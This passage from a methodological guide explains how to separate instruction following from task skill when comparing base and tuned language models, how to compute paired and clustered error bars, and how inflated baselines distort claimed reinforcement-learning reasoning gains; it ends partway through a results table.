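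With enough reviews, the tester can estimate how often the model follows the swap. Let *s* be the share of reviews it judges correctly and *f* the share on which it follows the swap. If following the swap does not depend on judging the review correctly, then

share of requested answers = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *f*)

and therefore

*f* = [share of requested answers − (1 − *s*)] ÷ (2*s* − 1)

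A model that scores 90 percent normally and 26 percent under the swap has an *f* of (0.26 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 0.2. It is good at judging sentiment and follows the swap a fifth of the time. If *s* is 50 percent, the denominator is zero, so the test measures instruction following only in models that can do the task.

Mistakes cancel less often when there are more labels. The contract company could ask the model to name the class listed after the clause's actual class, so that the right answer for a payment clause is "termination". A model that ignores the instruction writes "payment", and a confused model will often write one of the other two classes.

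### Labels that contradict habit

Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, turned this idea into a general method. A verbalizer is the set of words a model must use to label the classes in a task. For a positive film review, a natural verbalizer uses "positive", a neutral one uses an unrelated word such as "lake", and an unnatural one uses "negative". The researchers applied twelve verbalizers to each of nine two-class datasets, with 100 examples per combination. They gave the models instructions but no worked examples.

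Larger models generally did better with natural and neutral labels, and the strongest models scored almost the same with either. With unnatural labels, ChatGPT scored 11.8 points lower than with natural ones, and GPT-4 scored 15.7 points lower. When the researchers swapped the datasets' own class names, both models averaged about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

However, the average combines tasks on which the models almost always followed the instruction with tasks on which they almost never did. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, swapping the label names raised ChatGPT's score by 1 point and lowered GPT-4's by 5. On SICK, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, their scores fell by 96 and 99 points, to almost zero. Guessing would have produced much higher scores, so the models must have nearly always judged the sentences correctly and then written the usual label.

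Li and colleagues suggest that the swap is harder when the task needs more reasoning. In support of this, asking the models to think step by step helped a lot on the inference tasks but had little effect on sentiment. The models date from spring 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the warning about averages still applies.

### Knowledge questions with an added instruction

A tester can also add a small step after a knowledge question. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) takes questions from five existing benchmarks and asks models to do something simple with the correct option, such as print it in capitals or add one to it if it is a number. The baseline is the model's score when it only has to give the option's letter.

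For the earlier question about the Earth's core, the instruction might be to write the answer backwards, so the right response would be "nori". A program can classify "iron" as a failure to apply the instruction, and "amgam" as a correct reversal of the wrong option, magma. The researchers could classify about 80 percent of errors this way.

The table shows how much of each model's baseline score disappeared, on average, when it had to follow one of the added instructions.

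| Model | Baseline score | Share lost, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.36 | 90.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.81 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 52.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.83 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 36.2 |

Murthy and colleagues summarise the losses of large and frontier models as 40 to 50 percent, although two of the models above lost less. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B is uncertain because its losses on the individual instruction types average 49 percent.

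These losses partly reflect the difficulty of writing a word backwards, which is a separate skill from following instructions. Models process text as tokens, so a model may interpret the instruction correctly and still misspell the reversed word. A simple control would be to ask the model only to reverse the word "iron".

The benchmark also includes instructions that don't apply. For example, the instruction may be to add one to the answer if it is a number, but the answer is a word, so the model should print it unchanged. On most of these instructions, frontier models still scored 10 to 15 percent lower than when they were only asked to print the answer. This drop is better evidence of interference, because the model doesn't have to change the answer.

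### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models on three kinds of task. The conflicting instruction asked for a wrong option in multiple choice, the opposite label in sentiment classification and twice the correct answer in arithmetic. Their failure rate counts only questions that the model can answer:

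failure rate = (questions answered correctly under both instructions) ÷ (questions answered correctly under the ordinary instruction)

"Correctly" refers to the original answer in both places, so a model that obeys every time has a failure rate of zero. Here are the results for one dataset of each kind, in percent, averaged over three wordings of the instructions:

| Parameters | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | Failure rate | Rotten Tomatoes: accuracy | Failure rate | MultiArith: accuracy | Failure rate |
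|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 65.0 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 93.6 | 8.7 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 80.3 | 92.1 | 84.6 | 84.1 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 91.7 | 36.1 | 89.1 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 94.5 | 20.1 | 90.4 | 49.9 | 78.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 97.5 | 0.5 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 97.0 | 17.7 |

On the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, accuracy rises by only 10 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the failure rate falls from 94 to 9 percent. The small models could already judge most reviews, so the larger models mainly improved at following the unusual instruction.

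Another sentiment dataset shows why the formula leaves out questions the model gets wrong. When asked for the opposite label, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the true label for 10 percent of the texts. But it had misjudged about 10 percent under the ordinary instruction, and a model that misjudges a text and then reverses its label, as instructed, gives the true one. With the misjudged texts left out, the failure rate was 2.7 percent, so about three-quarters of the apparent failures to follow the instruction came from misjudged texts.

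Failure rates are hard to compare across tasks because random guessing gives a different rate in each. A model that picked at random under the conflicting instruction would fail 50 percent of the time with two labels, 25 percent with four options and almost never in arithmetic. In arithmetic, any number other than the original answer counts as success, even if it isn't the doubled answer, so a fair report would give the share of answers that were exactly double. The low failure rates for the two smallest models on MultiArith are also unreliable, because each model could solve only 10 to 16 of the 180 problems.

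Wording mattered most for mid-sized models. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57 percent across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. With only three values, a deviation that large means the best and worst wordings differed by at least 80 points. The model could evidently follow the instruction in one form and not in another, so testing a single wording would have given a very misleading result.

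Farajidizaji and Raina also switched off Qwen's thinking mode and, for the classification tasks, read the answer from the probabilities of the first token. The model therefore had to find the right answer and then change it before writing anything. A small model might understand the instruction but be unable to do both steps at once. Repeating the test with written working would show whether models fail for this reason or because they don't understand the instruction.

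### Swapping labels by example

None of these three studies tested base models. A base model may not respond to an instruction to swap labels, so the natural approach is to show it worked examples with the labels already swapped. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) did this with eight models, including the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

With eight SST-2 examples whose labels were swapped, the base model gave the swapped label in 62.6 percent of its readable answers, and the tuned model did so in 52.6 percent. By the formula above, the base model followed the swap on about 65 percent of reviews and the tuned model on 53 percent. On three of the other four two-label tasks, the base model's answers also differed from the true labels more often than the tuned model's.

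This result doesn't show that the base model is better at following instructions, because every prompt opened with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as positive or negative, and the swapped examples contradicted it. A tuned model that kept the true label was following that instruction. The experiment measures whether the instruction or the examples influence the model more. A fairer test of a matched pair would use an opening line that fits the swapped examples.

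Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot learn to reverse labels from examples, partly because their "semantic override rate" was zero in every experiment. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero even for a model that followed the swap perfectly.

The results on news topics are more informative. There are four topics, and the examples moved each label to the next topic. The tuned Llama model gave the true label 44 percent of the time, the shifted one 21 percent of the time, and neither one 35 percent of the time. With correct examples, it was right 86 percent of the time. The shifted examples seem to have confused the model without teaching it the new rule.

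A model that fails to learn a swap of answer labels from a prompt may still learn it through fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in *Navigate*, a task in which a model reads a series of steps and says whether they lead back to the start. Prompting with examples worked very poorly, while fine-tuning worked much better.

### The same fact in different forms

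In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested whether a model that can complete a sentence such as "The capital city of France is" can also retrieve the fact when asked for it in other forms. They followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, asking about each fact in six forms. They counted a form as learned once the model could reliably retrieve a quarter of the facts in it.

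| Form of the question | When the model learned it |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 training steps |
| Filling in a blank | 70,000 |
| Open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Choosing the option that is *not* correct | 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | The long-document stage, after midtraining |

Pretraining lasted roughly 1.4 million steps, so for most of that time the model could supply many facts that it could not reliably confirm or deny. But only the sentence-completion prompts had no instructions, while all the others told the model what to do and how to format the answer. The model may therefore have learned to answer true-or-false questions late partly because it had trouble following the instructions. Testing the same checkpoints with worked examples would show how much of the delay this explains.

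The researchers predicted that if a model stores each fact once and every form of question draws on that store, a fact available in one form should be available in any other form the model has learned. The fact was not available in the other form in 47.9 percent of the 1,031 cases they could test. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3 percent.

Those percentages probably overstate the case for separate stores. When a model has only just learned a form, it may retrieve as few as a quarter of the facts in it. A fact that the model can retrieve only somewhat later counts against the prediction, even if only its general handling of that form is still improving.

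A second experiment avoided this problem by using finished models. For each combination of a fact and a form, Elhelo and colleagues searched for a small set of internal components that the model needed only for that combination. For the official languages of countries, switching off such a set in Olmo 2 7B lowered accuracy on the chosen combination by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy fell by at most 8 percent on the same facts in other forms and on other facts in the same form. So at least some of the components a model uses to answer a question are specific to the question's form.

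Anyone who claims that a model "knows" a fact should state the form of the question. Failure in one form is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. Success at multiple choice is also weaker evidence than it looks, because picking Paris out of four cities takes less knowledge than producing the name. Of the facts that Olmo 3 first got right in multiple choice, in either version, only 3 to 42 percent were available on time in the forms other than true or false. For facts it first got right by completing sentences, the figure across the other forms was 62 to 94 percent.

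The same caution applies to comparisons of models. In the factual-recall test, for example, the base model led on sentence completion, but its lead might be smaller or larger on true-or-false questions. A tester comparing knowledge in a matched pair should use at least one question format that requires the model to produce the answer and one that requires it to recognise the answer.

### Models between base and tuned

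So far the instruction or the question has changed while the model stayed the same. Partial adaptation does the reverse. It subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's and adds only a fraction λ of the difference back to the base model:

*W*(λ) = *W*(base) + λ × [*W*(tuned) − *W*(base)]

The interpolated model is the base model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. If a weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.48 in the tuned model, it is 0.44 at λ = 0.5. Interpolating the weights needs no training.

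İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, applied it to 18 matched pairs, changing λ in steps of 1/8. They measured task performance on 21 datasets with worked examples in the prompt. For instruction following they used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model compares replies to open-ended requests with GPT-4's, giving a win rate that is then corrected for length. The last column shows how many points lower this win rate was for the best mixture than for the fully tuned model.

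| Model | Base | Tuned | Best mixture | λ of best mixture | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 0.25 | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | −15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 0.5 | −10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 0.625 | −0.9 |

The base model beat its tuned partner on the task benchmark in nine of the 18 pairs and lost in the other nine. But in 17 pairs, some mixture of the two beat both. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, whose base model did best. Instruction following usually kept improving up to or close to λ = 1, so the two scores peaked at different values of λ, which would not happen if both measured a single ability.

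In some large models, the win rate levelled off well before λ = 1. Removing three-eighths of the weight change from Llama 2 70B lowered its win rate by at most 1 percent in relative terms and raised its score on the task benchmark by 5.9 percent.

The researchers chose the best λ on the same datasets they report, which inflates the gains a little. Their plain-text prompts also suit a base model. İrsoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons why full tuning lowers the task score: the model forgets knowledge from pretraining, or it becomes too wordy for short, exact answers. Testing the mixtures with a chat template and a more tolerant scoring program would help distinguish them, since this should reduce only the wordiness problem. AlpacaEval isn't a pure measure of instruction following either, because a judge will also prefer better-informed replies.

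### Where the two abilities do not separate

One objection to all these tests is that a model has to understand a request before it can do any task, even one as ordinary as labeling a review. A swapped-label test therefore measures whether a model can depart from a familiar task. A base model that fails under both the ordinary and the swapped instructions gets no meaningful score for either ability. Measuring its task skill first with ordinary worked examples avoids part of this problem.

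Instruction following and task skill may also interfere with each other. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and described features of its correct answer, such as its length, its method or a word it contained. They added five of these features to the prompt as requirements and ran the model again. The model could have met every requirement by repeating its first answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 91.4 percent of the problems the second time, and 85.0 percent of those that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 50.8 percent of the programming problems it had solved before, despite scoring 90.9 percent on IFEval.

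Some of this loss is not caused by the requirements. As a control, the researchers rewrote mathematics problems to be as long as the versions with requirements, without changing their meaning. Scores still fell by an average of 5.4 points across six models, about half of the 10.6 points lost with the requirements, though the researchers call this drop negligible. The experiment also retested only problems that the models had already solved, so scores could only fall, even if a new prompt would have helped with other problems. Some of the failures were correct solutions in the wrong output format.

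The other half of the loss suggests that following instructions itself lowers task performance. If so, *s* in the formula above may be lower under an unusual instruction than under the ordinary one, which would make the estimate of *f* inaccurate. This matters little for film reviews, which are easy for strong models, and more for problems a model can barely solve.

How well the two abilities separate depends on the task:

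| Task | Separation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting texts into fixed classes, with changed labels | Clean | The usual answer and the requested answer always differ |
| Short arithmetic, with the result doubled | Clean if the model can write out its working | Doubling is easy, and both answers are exact |
| Multiple choice, with a wrong option requested | Partial | Several answers count as obedience, including bad guesses |
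| Knowledge questions, with the answer reversed | Partial | Reversing a word is a skill in itself |
| Summaries, drafting and advice | Poor | Working out what the reader wants is part of the skill |

For the last group, a tester can still vary how detailed the request is. The contract company might ask two models to summarise a lease for a tenant, first without guidance and then with a list of points to cover. If the weaker model catches up once it has the list, it was able to write the summary but had not worked out what a tenant needs to know. Whether that counts as poor instruction following or poor legal skill depends on how the company defines the task.

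## Analysing and reporting the results

In the invented contract example, task training raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 70 to 81 percent. Suppose the test had 500 clauses, so the model got 350 right before training and 405 after. Suppose also that 80 clauses went from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 55. With another 500 clauses of the same kind, these counts would differ slightly, and so would the 11-point gain.

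### The error bar on a gain

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error estimates how far a result typically moves from one draw to another. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question. Here that difference is 1 for 80 clauses, −1 for 25 and 0 for the other 395. With *d* for the difference on a question, *d̄* for the average difference and *n* for the number of questions,

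standard error = √[ Σ(*d* − *d̄*)² ÷ (*n* − 1) ] ÷ √*n*

If every answer is either right or wrong, this is almost exactly

√[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n* ] ÷ *n*

where *b* questions became right and *c* became wrong. For the contract test, it comes to √(105 − 6.05) ÷ 500, or 2.0 points. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 7 to 15 points.

A tester who had only the two averages would have to treat them as results on separate sets of clauses. The standard error would then be 2.7 points and the interval about 6 to 16. Pairing narrows the interval because the clauses that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. It requires no extra testing, but it does require the result for each question, which many papers don't publish. For those papers, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb based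 on comparisons of many pairs of models. On most tests, the paired standard error is close to √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*], where *p* is one model's score. For the contract test, the rule gives 2.05 points.

The same arithmetic shows whether a test is large enough. A test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 5.6 points for the company. Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions under plausible assumptions.

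These figures assume that the questions are independent. If the 500 clauses come from 50 contracts, clauses from one contract share a drafter and a style, and the model may improve on all of them or none. The remedy is to add up the deviations within each contract before squaring:

clustered standard error = √[ Σ over contracts of (Σ of *d* − *d̄* within the contract)² ] ÷ *n*

In the extreme case, all ten clauses in each contract change the same way. The company then has only 50 separate observations, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the interval includes zero. Real tests can come close to this. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) is designed for paired and clustered comparisons.

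A tester also has to state what quantity the error bar describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Claims about skill almost always concern the second. The first would be enough if the company had a fixed archive of 500 clauses and would never see another. The choice of clauses would then add no uncertainty, and only variation in the model's answers would matter.

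### Why an interaction is less certain than a gain

With eight worked examples in the untrained models' prompts, the base model gained 21 points from task training and the tuned model gained 11, so the interaction is 10 points. Suppose that the base model got 150 more clauses right and 45 more wrong. Its gain has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the two gains vary independently, their squared errors add, and the interaction has a standard error of

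√(2.6² + 2.0²) = 3.3 points

The 95 percent interval runs from about 3.5 to 16.5, so the choice of clauses alone is unlikely to explain the interaction, but the size of the interaction is very uncertain. A more accurate method is to calculate the interaction separately for each clause, as a number from −2 to 2, and apply the paired formula to those numbers. If the two models tend to improve on the same clauses, the standard error will be smaller than 3.3.

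When two gains are equally uncertain, the standard error of the interaction, which is the difference between them, is 1.4 times that of either gain and twice that of their average. Interactions also tend to be smaller than the effects they modify. Gelman (2023) shows in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that an experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect has only a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When such an experiment finds a significant interaction, the estimate is on average more than three times too large.

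A common mistake is to test each model's gain separately and compare whether the results are significant. Suppose one model gains 5 points and the other gains 3, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Only the 5-point gain is significant, but the gains differ by 2 points with a margin of error of 5.7, so there is no evidence that training helped one model more.

### Points or log-odds

Suppose that training takes a weak model from 22 to 40 percent and a strong one from 80 to 92. The weak model gained more percentage points, 18 against 12. Many statisticians would instead use log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

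log-odds = ln [ *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) ]

By this measure the weak model gained 0.86 and the strong one 1.06, so the interaction has changed direction.

Percentage points count extra right answers. Log-odds suit the assumption that each model has a level of skill, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. One extra unit of skill then raises the chance of success on a question from 50 to 73 percent, but from 90 to only 96 percent. Psychologists have known that equal gains in skill can look unequal in percentage points since Loftus (1978) argued, in *On interpretation of interactions*, that a result in probabilities is interesting only for what it reflects about an underlying process. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, show how this point prevents mistaken conclusions about forgetting and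 ageing.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. For example, if training raises the base model's score and lowers the tuned model's, no such change of scale can make the two effects equal. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genes that raise a trait in one environment and lower it in another.

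The contract company's interaction lacks that guarantee, since both models improved, but it is fairly robust. The base model went from 58 to 79 and the tuned model from 70 to 81, and the base model's gain is larger in both points and log-odds (1.00 against 0.60). Both gains include the range from 70 to 79, so they would be equal only on a scale where the 2 points from 79 to 81 counted as much as the 12 points from 58 to 70. The gains from 22 to 40 and from 80 to 92 don't overlap, so which is larger depends on the scale.

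Guessing complicates the lower end, where a score of 22 percent on a four-class test is no better than chance. One correction is to use the share of the distance from chance to a perfect score:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Correcting for guessing can also reverse a comparison. In ordinary log-odds, a rise from 30 to 40 percent is 0.44 and a rise from 80 to 90 percent is 0.81. After correcting for a 25 percent chance of guessing right, the same rises are 1.25 and 0.86. The correction also assumes that a model without skill guesses evenly among the options, which is false if its answers are unreadable or it always picks one class.

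Log-odds magnify noise when scores are near the maximum. On a 500-question test, one more right answer changes the log-odds by 0.008 at 50 percent and by 0.22 at 99 percent. Errors in the answer key can also stop a perfect model from reaching 100 percent. Rescaling the scores cannot recover information missing from the test results, so it is better to use a test on which none of the four scores is close to chance or to the maximum. A trial on validation questions will show whether a test meets this condition.

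The tester should choose the scale before seeing the test scores, because otherwise it is easy to pick the one that gives the more interesting answer. The right scale usually depends on the claim. A company that pays someone to correct each misfiled clause should use percentage points. For a claim about skill, it is more defensible to use log-odds with an allowance for guessing, or the generalized linear mixed models that NIST demonstrates, which estimate the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together but require more assumptions. The other scale is worth reporting too. If a different model gained more on each scale, the paper should report the gains on both and make no claim about the interaction.

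### Seeds and small tests

When a model samples its answers, its score on the same test can change with the seed, the number that starts the random choices. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on AMC'23, which has 40 problems worth 2.5 points each.

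The paper describes spreads of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but they are more likely the distance between high and low runs. Independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and most of the paper's own AIME'24 figures lie between 2 and 8. Here are some of them, in percent, with the standard deviation across ten seeds for AIME'24 and three for MATH500:

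| Model | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1, trained from it | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| DeepScaleR, trained from it | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruction-tuned | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the starting model. They advise running tests this small with at least ten random seeds.

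Ten seeds per model are not enough to interpret the AIME'24 result for the matched Qwen pair. The base model leads by 5 points, and seed variation gives that lead a standard error of only 1.7, but every run used the same 30 problems. As Wang explains, repeated runs reveal the noise in a model's answers, and averaging reduces it, but they cannot show the noise from the choice of questions. By Wang's rule of thumb, the lead would have a total standard error of about 7 points with one run of each model. Part of that comes from seed variation, and removing that part leaves roughly 5 points from the choice of problems, which is as large as the lead itself. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the tuned model leads by almost 19 points.

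Averaging is still worth the computation. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between two typical models is 11 points with an unpaired comparison, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many answers. Miller warns against lowering the temperature instead, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between questions.

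The equipment used for an evaluation can also change the scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, and AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points even after averaging over seeds. Evaluators should therefore run both members of a matched pair on the same machines and software.

### Prompts, training runs and model families

Results also vary with the wording of the questions, and for some models they vary a great deal, as the swapped-label tests showed. A tester can put each question in several wordings and average the results, but five wordings of 100 questions are not 500 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its wordings. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines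 are 40 to 60 percent too small. If a standard error is 50 percent too small, the true one is double the reported one, and an interval of 7 to 15 points becomes 3 to 19.

None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. The company measured its 11-point gain on one trained model, and training again on the same labelled clauses in a different order would produce a different model. Suppose that three runs gave gains of 8, 11 and 14 points. Their average has a standard error of 1.7, but with only three runs the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 3.5 to 18.5, and it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of clauses. A company can ignore this variation if it will deploy the model it tested, but researchers who attribute the gain to the dataset need to account for it.

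Studies that compare many models have a similar problem, because models from one family share training data, developers and often weights, and so tend to err in the same direction. Five of the nine models in the seed experiment started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which was also one of the nine. A finding that holds for all six could reflect a peculiarity of that one model. In Khalil and Mourad's factual-recall comparison, both pairs in which the base model clearly led were Gemma 3 models.

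In their study of 56 base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accounted for correlation between models in the same family by clustering standard errors by family. This method works poorly with only a few families. Someone with eight matched pairs from three families should report the average result for each family and avoid a significance test that treats the eight pairs as independent.

Comparing many models also produces false positives. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would find 0.75 significant differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) develops tests for this situation. For a claim about one matched pair, it is simpler to name that pair in advance.

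### What a report must contain

Readers can check very few published results. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined 50,461 results in a public database and found that 96.5 percent lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the limit on answer length. Some of the missing settings may be in papers that the database does not draw on. Of 181 groups of results that each came from more than one organisation, 51.9 percent contained scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold. The threshold does not account for sampling noise, which causes part of these differences, but nobody can tell how much without the settings.

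A reader who wants to check a comparison between a base model and its tuned partner needs

1. the exact checkpoint of every model, with file versions, and the base model from which each tuned model came;
2. what the developers have disclosed about instruction data and similar tasks in each training stage, with "unknown" where they have disclosed nothing;
3. the full prompts, including chat templates and worked examples, and how many prompts the tester tried for each model;
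4. the decoding method, temperature, answer limit, stopping rule and number of seeds;
5. the program that extracted and checked the answers, with its version and the results of any marking by hand;
6. the number of unreadable answers for each model in each condition, and how the tester scored them;
7. every cell of the design, including any that spoil the story, with the number of questions, paired error bars and preferably the result for each question;
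8. the origin of each baseline score. In the comparison of reasoning models by Wang and Heckel, for example, the base model's published score came from the paper that introduced Oat-Zero, one of the fine-tuned models it was compared with.

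## A worked case: reasoning gains from reinforcement learning

The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the developers reported that the model's accuracy and answer length both rose during training. The model also began to reconsider what it had written, often with phrases such as "wait", which the developers called an "aha moment". Results like these popularized the claim that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives base models mathematical reasoning they lacked.

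The usual evidence that reinforcement learning improves reasoning is a comparison of benchmark scores before and after training. A gain could come from new reasoning skill, but it could also come from a bad prompt for the base model, practice with the answer format, or leaked test problems. The training may also have made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already find occasionally.

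### What the training rewards

In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these models, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

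Longer answers are weak evidence of better reasoning, because GRPO favours long wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the algorithm divides each answer's contribution by its length, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. When the researchers corrected the formula, wrong answers became much shorter and the model reasoned as well as before.

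They also looked for the aha moment in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero. Its answers to 500 competition problems already contained "Aha", "wait" and attempts to check earlier steps. R1-Zero did this more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

### The base model's prompt

Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero start from Qwen2.5 models. Liu and colleagues tested two of these models with four prompts. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers, with tags around each part. Qwen's own chat template asks for step-by-step reasoning. The third prompt includes four worked examples, and the fourth is only the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and the average over five mathematics tests.

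| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B: MATH500 | Average | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Bare question | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

A researcher who used the R1 template as the baseline for the larger model could credit reinforcement learning with the model's entire final score. The model scored higher with the bare question than with worked examples, which is unusual for a base model. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained on text that pairs questions with answers, since the developers had reported using chat data in pretraining. The Qwen2.5 models always tried to answer a bare question. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often of the models tested, so it is probably the closest of them to a pure base model.

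The researchers then trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning from three of these starting points. With a suitable set of training problems, it averaged about 40 percent each time. Because the starting scores differed, the gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with Qwen's template and 7 with the bare question. Most of the 32-point gain was therefore accuracy that the model had lost because of the R1 template and regained in training.

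With Qwen's template, training on GSM8K's grade-school problems gave the best result, nearly doubling the average score on much harder tests. The model can hardly have learned competition mathematics from simple word problems, so this training probably brought out skill that it already had.

### Baselines measured again

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with Qwen's official figures or with the standardised tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, this baseline score was far too low. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than the

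original model did in a proper test. Chandak et al. attribute the low baseline scores to unsuitable temperatures, answer formats, extraction rules and length limits.

One of the seven papers is *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). Graphcore Research's summary of it puts its baseline about 15 points below the re-measured one. Another of the seven papers describes training a model on a single example, and its scores are listed in Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the critique, *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), is not among the seven but has the same problem. It is best known for comparing models over many attempts at each problem. All figures are percentages on MATH500, and the re-measured ones come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

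| Study | Model | Base, as reported | Base, re-measured | After training, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spurious Rewards*, with correct rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| Training on one example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Yue and colleagues, with GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.5 | 64.6 | 74.4 |

Subtracting the re-measured baseline cuts the three gains from 29, 38 and 40 points to 14, 22 and 10. But this subtraction mixes two test set-ups. If the better set-up also raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the original gains would be right after all. The comparison needs both models in the same set-up, which Hochlehnert and colleagues provide for several pairs:

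| Base model and trained version | MATH500: base | Trained | AIME'25: base | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Oat-Zero | 51.7 | 73.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
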